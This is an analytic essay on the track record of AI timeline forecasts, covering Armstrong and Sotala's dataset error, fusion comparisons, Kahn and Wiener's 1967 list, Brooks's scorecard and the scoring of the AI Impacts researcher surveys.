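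The claim that AI is always about 20 years away comes from a cluster of predictions at about that distance. The cynical explanation is that a forecaster who says 20 years gets credit for working on something important, but will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer to predict dates about 20 years away.

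Forecasters can also keep predicting the same wait for a more innocent reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is 0.97ᵗ, which falls to one half at about 23 years. If a decade passes without human-level AI and the forecaster sees no reason to change the 3%, the median wait is still about 23 years. AI Impacts makes a similar point without the numbers, but still counts an unchanging wait as some evidence against the forecasts. A lot happened in AI over those decades, and forecasters who were using that information should probably have changed their estimates.

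### The misread column

The claim about experts came from a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Other columns recorded how each person had arrived at a forecast, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, the same as the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

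"Expert authority" appears to mean that a forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computing power would therefore have counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted an AI researcher would have counted as an expert. Darrach was counted as an expert, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Five people, including Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they made several forecasts and explained only some of them. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously doubtful as a guide to expertise, though another 30 were doubtful for other reasons.

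When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by what they actually did, the groups looked different. It separated researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, from other AI researchers. Armstrong then recalculated how far ahead each group's forecasts were:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
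| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are consistent with small groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If so, the first column compares seven AGI researchers with six other AI researchers, and the difference between them could easily be luck. The median dates differ in the same direction, however. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. One likely reason is that people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this selection makes experts' dates decades too early.

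So the corrected data don't show that experts and non-experts think alike. They also can't show whether experts are more accurate, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expertise adds nothing might still be true, but this comparison is not evidence for it.

The finding of wide disagreement still holds, because it doesn't depend on the column. Forecasts 50 years apart can't all be accurate, whoever made them. The forecasts also still cluster, but less tightly. In the original data, 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong's recalculation needed a wider window, 10 to 25 years ahead, to reach the same share. Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose such dates in every group except "everyone else", but they make up only about a quarter of the forecasts by AI researchers outside AGI.

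AI Impacts uses an invented example to show a separate problem with the resemblance to failed forecasts. In it, people always divide their forecasts evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, making one of each in 1980, 1990 and 2000. By the end of 2010, three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than the full set. If the two sets look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer forecasts probably differ from the older ones, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion.

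On their own, the 15 failures are also weak evidence about accuracy. Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be scored are those that have already failed, so the hit rate has to be zero.

AI Impacts compared older and newer forecasts in a set of 65, after removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adding a few others. The predicted waits were similar for forecasts made before 2000 and those made since. But all six forecasts from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the chance that all six would be is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The earliest public forecasts therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later ones.

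Even the cleaned collection isn't a fair sample of the field. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the search. People who publish forecasts may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. The survey dates were about ten years later in roughly half of the cases and similar in the rest.

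### Forecasting AI within one's own lifetime

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates that would let them live to see AI. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. In its strict form, the law is that people expect AI towards the end of their lives, just in time for it to save them from death.

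Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A larger share fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast, a window of about the same width, so a fixed wait explains the dates better than life expectancy does. The misread column doesn't affect this result.

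The forecasters' ages provide a better test of the law. If it were true, a 30-year-old could forecast a wait of 50 years, but a 70-year-old would have to forecast about 15, so age and wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts calculated a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

A looser version of the law, that most people expect AI within their lifetimes, is probably true but is weak evidence of their motives. The median prediction in the collection was for AI in about 30 years, and most people under 50 can expect to live that long. Minsky was 33 when he wrote that machines might surpass us "within our lifetime", so he was allowing roughly half a century.

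### Fusion power

Fusion power is the usual example of another technology that has long been forecast but not achieved. In 1960, the year of Simon's forecast, a report predicted that Europe would have about 250 fusion power plants in 20 years, according to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021). Both forecasts were for 1980, and neither has come true. In February 1968, David Rose thought that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years and that fusion power might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the electricity grid (Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*). On that timeline, it would have reached the grid by 2003 at the latest.

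More recent fusion forecasts have failed too. In 2010, Ed Moses, then director of the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, promised "clean fusion power this decade" in a talk for Long Now. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several dates that private companies missed. Lockheed claimed in 2014 that it would have a small prototype in five years and a commercial application within a decade. Tri Alpha planned a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Manheimer expects every private fusion company to fail, and he chose promises they had already broken, so his list doesn't show how often such promises fail.

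Nobody seems to have made a systematic count of fusion forecasts. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) came closest in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They collected statements from 45 publications between 1986 and 2022 and recorded how many years away each publication placed either a first plant supplying the grid or commercial fusion power. They caution that their review is not systematic.

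If the forecasts had been right, the predicted wait would have shrunk by ten years every decade. Straight lines fitted to the data show it shrinking by only 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for commercial power, and even those trends could be chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17). Curves fit the data better, and show forecasters becoming more pessimistic until the early 2000s and more optimistic afterwards. The curves put a first plant 19.3 years away in about 1993 and 17.8 years away in 2023.

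Takeda and colleagues see the recent fall as a sign that progress is accelerating, but their data support this only weakly. About a dozen of the statements they counted as forecasts are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. That number falls from 50 in the examples from 1996 to 2011, to 40 in 2014 and 2015, and to 30 from 2018 onwards. Some of the apparent optimism about commercial fusion may therefore come from people telling the joke with a smaller number.

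Fusion researchers also differ in how they remember the forecasts. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws on 60 years in the field and recalls that the promised wait for a reactor grew with the age of the research, from ten years when the programmes were ten years old to 30 years when they were 30. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, write that the main approach, which confines hot gas with magnets, has been "20 years away" from breaking even for more than half a century. They favour other approaches and think this one has no future in civilian power.

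Some fusion forecasts, unlike famous AI forecasts such as Simon's, depended on a stated level of funding. An American plan from 1976 included a level of spending at which fusion would never succeed. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* puts American spending at about $1 billion a year between 1975 and 1982, but only $300–400 million a year between 2000 and 2012, which was too little by the plan's own standard. If a forecaster predicted fusion by 2000 on the condition that it was adequately funded, the missed date alone doesn't refute the forecast.

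People have expected a breakthrough in 20 or 30 years, decade after decade, in fusion as well as in AI. This comparison can't show that AI forecasts are as accurate as technology forecasts in general, because people choose fusion for being famously late and leave out the technologies that arrived on time.

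## Do AI forecasts do better or worse when one study covers many technologies?

Having the same people judge one list of forecasts about many technologies is a fairer test than the comparison with fusion, because a strict or lenient scoring rule then affects every field alike. Two studies of this kind found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than the rest. It is less clear that this advantage extends to AI.

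### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) compared the list with what had happened.

Eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable forecast that had come true, and a 2 meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant the forecast might still come true, a 4 meant it was wrong, and a 5 meant it left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

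This rule is fairly strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail, even though most of the panel thought it had come true. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, aerospace, defence, materials, infrastructure and transport, health, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

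The 80% hit rate could still be partly luck. If the nine fields were the same size, each would have about eleven forecasts, and 80% would mean nine hits. If every field had a true hit rate of 45%, any one field would have only a 1.5% chance of doing that well, but the chance that at least one of the nine would is about 13%. The result is more convincing because Kott and Perconti later found the same pattern in military forecasts from the 1990s.

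None of the nine fields is AI or robotics, so the 80% is a score for computers in general. Three of the four best-rated forecasts on the whole list were about computers or communication: cheap worldwide communication, "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. All three predicted that existing kinds of machine would become cheaper, better and more common, and none required a machine to do anything we would call intelligent.

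Having the same judges for every field doesn't make the forecasts equally difficult, and Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts may have been easy. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was, so there is no baseline. If most engineers already expected businesses to fill up with computers, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it. The worst-rated forecasts were much bolder. Two were about human hibernation, one was about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and one was about cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

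Kahn and Wiener also indicated how confident they were, which is rare in forecasts this old. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This might mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by then, or that they considered 90–95 of them likely, with "likely" meaning something like 65–90%.

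Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of its 100 innovations had to have a probability above 83%.

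On that reading they were very overconfident, but much less so about computers. If they gave every forecast a 92.5% chance, their Brier score would be about 0.18 in computers and communication, and 0.43 or worse in every other field. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so their confidence improved their score in computing and worsened it in the other fields.

### Computers and robots in defence research

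Two studies for the US Department of Defense come closer to AI because they include a category for "autonomous or robotic technologies". *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in the first study, forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data were not enough to explain why.

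The first study had 310 forecasts with known outcomes. The second, from 2012, had more than three times as many. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the team used 2,016 other documents to establish the outcomes of 1,055. They scored a forecast by whether the event had happened near the predicted time, a harder test than Albright's single deadline of 2000.

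New Space Economy reports that the larger study also found the advantage for computers and robots. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the larger study extended the first and probably includes many of the same forecasts. The website's article also doesn't always separate the two studies' results.

The better results for computers and robots could be chance. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of each forecast, including technology area, and only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. With 310 forecasts spread over several technology areas, only a large difference between areas would have been detectable. For example, if two areas had 30 forecasts each and hit rates of around 40%, the rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant in a standard test.

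If the advantage is real, it may be because people can forecast computers by extending trends, and quantitative methods beat qualitative ones in this sample. New Space Economy makes a similar suggestion when it says that some technologies produce more numerical data than others. But the researchers recorded each forecast's method, so if greater use of trend analysis were the whole explanation, they should have been able to see it in their data. It could still be part of the explanation. An engineer who has watched chips get cheaper for twenty years may rely on the trend without calculating anything, and the study would presumably record the forecast as expert opinion.

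Fye and colleagues also found that experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Asking experts produced more forecasts of events that had happened by the time of the study than any other method did. If this is also true of AI, researchers who expect human-level AI could be right that it is coming even if their dates are of little use.

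### Brooks's predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight

Neither study includes forecasts about recent AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded iRobot, provides a newer comparison. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Having the same forecaster and judge in all three fields makes them easier to compare, but Brooks is judging his own predictions.

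Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his 2018 predictions held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers had considered them very pessimistic at the time. In mid-2026, he settled seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and left 19 open.

Most of the predictions are that something will not happen before a certain year ("no earlier than"). Others are that something will happen by a certain year, and a few are that it will not happen in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050. His tables contain 53 dates, counting each separately. Of the 34 he has settled, 25 only rule out something happening before a certain year.

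A "no earlier than" prediction can be correct and still much too optimistic. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the prediction as correct, but he also calls it "probably wildly optimistic". In 2018 he predicted that freeways would have no lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028. Both predictions would be correct even if these things never happened. A high hit rate on such predictions shows that Brooks was right to doubt people who expected faster progress, but not that he knew when anything would happen.

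The other predictions are more informative. He has settled nine of them, and he concedes in his comments that one of the five about AI and two of the four about spaceflight were too early. These numbers are far too small to show that he predicts one subject better than the other. The table shows some of the clearer cases and some of the most disputed.

| Prediction | Field | Brooks's date | What happened |
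|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | AI | 2023–2027 | Large language models, 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | AI | 2025 | Not achieved, by his standard |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Cars | Not before 2032 | Disputed: Waymo offered something similar by the start of 2025 |
| People reach orbit on a US rocket | Space | 2019–2021 | SpaceX, 2020 |
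| A second US company launches people into orbit | Space | By 2022 | Boeing, June 2024 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | Space | 2022–2026 | Not on course to happen by the end of 2026 |

The spaceflight results are easy to check because they depend on whether a rocket carried people into orbit. The AI results depend much more on Brooks's judgement. His best AI prediction was that a new "big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He identifies it as large language models, whose key paper appeared in June 2017, and admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the big thing would be. A stricter judge could reject this prediction, because he had said the big thing would be "beyond deep learning" (deep learning uses neural networks with many layers), and he describes language models as built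 on networks with even more layers.

Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is harder to judge. He acknowledges that Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. If it counts, he was about eight years too pessimistic. He says it doesn't really count, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His objection has some merit. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that some of them waited in the road and blocked traffic. But passengers can still order a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and many people would call that a driverless taxi.

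Brooks also predicted that fifty large US cities would not have such services before 2028, and for this prediction he has decided to count cars with remote helpers. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he would almost certainly be right under either definition. He is open about changing the rule, but an independent judge would apply one definition to both predictions. Brooks also grades some predictions before their deadlines, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a robotics company.

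### What the companies promised

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that company executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says none of those had come true, though some were seven years overdue. This result depends partly on his strict definition of self-driving. It is also weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be, because nearly all the forecasts would fail together if cars were harder to automate than the industry believed.

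The spaceflight promises that Brooks records suggest that this sort of optimism isn't peculiar to AI. At the start of 2018, SpaceX and Boeing both planned to launch people into orbit that year. SpaceX did it in 2020 and Boeing in 2024, for signed errors of +2 and +6 years. SpaceX also planned to land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the wait and predicted 2026 at the earliest, which he now thinks was also far too optimistic. In 2019, the US government announced a Moon landing for 2024, and by the start of 2026 the official date was 2027.

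Forecasts for air taxis, which are small electric aircraft that take off vertically, have done even worse. A 2022 market report predicted that air taxis would earn $1.5 billion in 2025, but they earned nothing.

These examples are not a fair sample, because Brooks mostly made predictions about technologies he thought people were overselling. In 2018 he made no predictions about Falcon 9, a SpaceX rocket that had already flown 46 times. Eight years later the total was 582, which he calls one of his biggest surprises. A list with more technologies like Falcon 9 would make the companies look better. Still, if executives are too optimistic about rockets and aircraft as well as self-driving cars, the explanation probably has more to do with executives than with AI, since early dates help them attract investors and customers.

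### Is it because computing gets cheaper?

Albright thinks Kahn and Wiener did well on computers because the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967, while performance was rising. Cheaper technology then made it cheaper to experiment, so more people could contribute improvements, which helped keep costs falling. He recommends that forecasters look for other technologies with trends like this.

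This would explain why forecasters did better on computers than on hibernation, which had no such trend. It also fits the slow progress Brooks has seen in robotics. He wrote in 2018 that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years, and in 2026 he still described progress on jointed hands as very slow. Computers became much cheaper over the same period. Cheaper chips are not enough for a robot that helps someone out of bed, because it also needs good hands and a way to control how hard it pushes.

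Someone who had forecast battery costs perfectly could still have been badly wrong about electric car sales, because sales also depend on government policy. Electric cars made up 89% of new car sales in Norway in 2024, largely because Norway taxes purchases of petrol cars. In the US, their share jumped to 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 because buyers rushed to use a tax credit before it ended. The spread of driverless taxis similarly depends on city officials, the cost of remote staff and whether residents will tolerate traffic jams.

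Human-level AI is a harder case again, because nobody knows how much computing it needs. Suppose that the price of computing halves every h years, and that some task becomes affordable once the price has fallen by a factor of R. The wait is

wait = h × log₂ R

With a halving time of two years, a task that needs computing to be 1,000 times cheaper is about 20 years away, and one that needs it to be a million times cheaper is about 40 years away. A forecaster who knows the trend exactly, but knows only that R is between 1,000 and a million, is still uncertain by 20 years. But if R is known to be 1,000 and the halving time turns out to be two and a half years instead of two, the forecast is off by only five years.

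When businesses already use a product, as they did computers in 1967, forecasters can see roughly how much cheaper it has to get before many more businesses will buy it. But when Simon made his chess forecast, he could expect computers to get faster without knowing how fast one would have to be to beat Kasparov. The formula also assumes that cheaper computing is the only thing missing. If human-level AI also needs a new idea, the trend gives at best an earliest date.

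So Albright's 80% is probably a reasonable guide for forecasts of computing prices, and perhaps for AI benchmarks with a long and steady record of scores, but I wouldn't apply it to human-level AI.

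## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

No trend leads to a date for human-level AI, so most people who want a date have asked AI researchers. The largest of these surveys is by AI Impacts, which has run it four times since 2016. Nobody can score the answers about human-level AI yet, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry, and AI has since reached some of them.

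### Who answered, and how

The first survey went to people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report that they contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey used the same two conferences, but in 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts paid participants and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk.

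The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI, which only requires machines to match people. A smaller group of respondents instead estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The last two columns show the year by which each group gave its milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

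| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts published the newest results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates and response rate for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The article reports 2,052 replies, some of which AI Impacts removed because the invitations had gone to the wrong people.

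Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Some name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Others give the probability that the event will happen within 10, 25 and 50 years (the intervals used in 2016). AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averages the curves:

pooled probability by year t = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability on person i's curve. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

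This method especially affects later dates such as 2138, which are partly a product of the fitted curve. Respondents who gave probabilities were asked only about the next 50 years, so any later date for them comes from the curve's shape. A gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that machines may never do every task.

The pooled date also depends on who replies. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Grace and colleagues found that people who replied differed only slightly from people who didn't in seniority, citations, gender and country. But staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the newest survey, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues.

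### The moving date

Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 19 years earlier. The date given in 2016 is still 35 years away, so this change doesn't show that the 2016 respondents were wrong. They also gave a 10% chance of it happening by 2025. It didn't happen, which is the outcome they considered more likely.

Well-calibrated forecasters change their minds when they get news, but they can't know in advance which way. If someone gives a 30% chance of an event by 2050 and knows that next year they will say 40%, they should say 40% now. The date by which they give the event a 50% chance may still move gradually later in years with little news, because each year without the event rules out some of the early dates. It can then move sharply earlier after a breakthrough.

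The largest change in the 50% date, from 2060 to 2047, happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them. The change looks smaller as a probability. The 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave 50% by 2047, about 17 percentage points more.

We can check whether that is too much movement for a calibrated group. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of their changes up to the moment the outcome is known add up to p(1 − p) on average. For p = 0.33, that is about 0.22. The rise in 2023 contributed 0.17², or about 0.03, which is roughly an eighth of the expected total.

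The direction of the moves is slightly more suspicious, because all three were towards earlier dates. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight. The first move was also only a year, or two years using the 2059 date that Portfolio gives for the 2022 survey. This is weak evidence that researchers react to news too slowly. Anyone who extrapolates the trend by taking another decade off the newest date is assuming that researchers still react too slowly.

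Survey dates can also easily change because of small samples or different questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which respondents from 2016 answered some of the same questions again. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could be chance. An older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), had a median of 2040–2050. Its question was about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which should arrive sooner than one that beats people at everything, so the earlier date may not mean that researchers had pushed back their forecasts by 2016.

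### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also covered 32 milestones, each put to a random group of at least 24 respondents. In the best-known grading, *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk* magazine, 2023), Scott Alexander counted eleven of the milestones as achieved by June 2023. A negative signed error means the forecast was too late.

| Milestone | 2016 median | Achieved | Signed error |
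|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2021 | +0.5 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those seen in training | 2021 | 2022 | +1 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | +1 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a video | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
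| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |

Alexander judged the survey "just right", with six forecasts too early and six (the last six in the table) too late. He seems to have counted forecasts that were off by a year or less as on time, which leaves six overdue milestones that were forecast too early: translating as well as a fluent amateur, handling telephone banking, beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

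The six late forecasts all had a median of exactly 2026, ten years after the survey. So did the forecasts for nine other milestones, including assembling any Lego set and writing a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's. Since nearly half of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, many respondents were probably using "ten years" to mean "hard but possible", and may have had no particular year in mind.

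Some of the gradings are disputable. Alexander counts the 3D model and speech transcription as achieved in his first table but not in his later ones. A strict judge might also doubt that the ChatGPT of 2022 answered factual questions better than an expert, since it often made things up. His forecast dates are disputable too. He praises the researchers for predicting the history essay exactly, with a median of 2023, but Grace and colleagues give 2026 for essays. The difference may arise because they use the pooled curves, while Alexander says he used medians. By the pooled curves, 20 of the 32 milestones were due within ten years, while 28 have a date of 2026 or earlier in Alexander's table.

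The 2016 respondents may have made a much larger error about mathematics. They did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 along with 722 manuscripts written by one of its models. Many include machine-checked proofs, and OpenAI says that the results without them could contain errors. If mathematicians judge that some of this work meets the journal standard, the forecast was 40 years too late. The summary below shows how much the score depends on such choices.

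| Which milestones count | Number | Mean signed error | Median signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven in Alexander's first table | 11 | −2.1 | −4 |
| Without the 3D model and speech transcription | 9 | −1.6 | 0 |
| All eleven, with the essay forecast for 2026 | 11 | −2.4 | −4 |
| All eleven, plus theorems achieved in 2026 | 12 | −5.3 | −4 |
| Every milestone due by 2023, achieved or not | 11 | Not yet known | At least +1 |

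The last row shows an error in the opposite direction because it handles censoring differently. In June 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could be on the list of achievements only if it had arrived early, so scoring achievements alone makes the forecasts look too late. Scoring only the forecasts that had fallen due makes them look too early, because the most optimistic forecasts fall due first. Of the eleven milestones whose forecasts had fallen due, AI achieved two by the forecast year and another three within a year after it. Since the forecasts are medians, we would expect about half to be achieved on time.

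A better test uses a date chosen in advance and includes every milestone. The survey allows this because some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach each milestone within ten years, and those ten years ended in mid-2026. Someone who now judged which of the 32 milestones had been reached could calculate a Brier score without censoring. The score would still depend on a few dozen answers per milestone and on some debatable judgments.

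### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 survey used the same milestones, and Alexander thinks its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time he graded it, all earlier than the new median forecasts, by between 2 years (for the history essay) and 10 years (for questions with no definite answer). Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges.

Three of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, for example, but the respondents' median date for that milestone was 2027. The answers about these three show that many researchers didn't know what AI could already do, or assumed that the question meant something harder, so those answers are not forecasts. According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT achieved five of the remaining six milestones three months after the survey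 closed. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

The absence of late arrivals is weak evidence, because the earliest median in the 2022 list was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no forecast could have been overdue by June 2023. The evidence against the researchers is that at least five of the 29 milestones with genuine forecasts arrived before the year to which they had given a 10% chance, when a calibrated group would expect at most three. But these five arrived with a single product, so they count as one large surprise, which is much weaker evidence than five separate ones.

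The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers expected the Angry Birds milestone to come first, but AI still had not reached it when he wrote.

One suspicion is that people pick a wait that sounds reasonable and repeat it whenever someone asks. If so, the median dates should have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas stable forecasts would not have moved. The typical milestone moved three years later. Part of that delay is legitimate, since a milestone that hasn't arrived after six years is probably harder than it looked. Repeating the same wait also can't explain why the researchers made some dates much earlier. The date for AI to prove publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, to 2037, and the date for matching the top competitors in the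 Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 24 years earlier, to 2027.

### Two questions, two forecasts

All these scores treat the survey's dates as the researchers' beliefs, but the dates change with the wording of the question. Researchers who were asked for the year when AI would have an even chance of classifying unfamiliar images said 2020. Others were asked how likely this was by 2026 and said 50%. It happened in 2021, so the forecast was one year too early with the first wording and five years too late with the second. AI Impacts averages the two versions because earlier research doesn't clearly show which is more accurate.

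The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is far larger. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. In every survey it has been later, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap comes from the questions and not from differences between respondents.

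In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then go unused for generations. Alexander thinks most of them had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because the one about all occupations followed a list of particular jobs, which could have made people think of the hardest ones to automate. In 2016 that list included the job of AI researcher, and the median wait for automating it was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. The wait for all tasks, which must include AI research, was 45 years. Portfolio reports that the team behind the newest survey still doesn't know why the gap is so large.

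How well calibrated AI researchers appear depends on which survey question is scored. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2061. Asked about all occupations, they gave 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122, which on a straight line is about 20% by 2061. If machines can do everything by then, the squared error is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.64 for the second, so the second looks much worse. If machines still can't do every occupation, the errors are 0.25 and 0.04, and the second looks much better. The two answers can't both be calibrated, and someone could praise or dismiss the researchers by choosing the question after the outcome is known.

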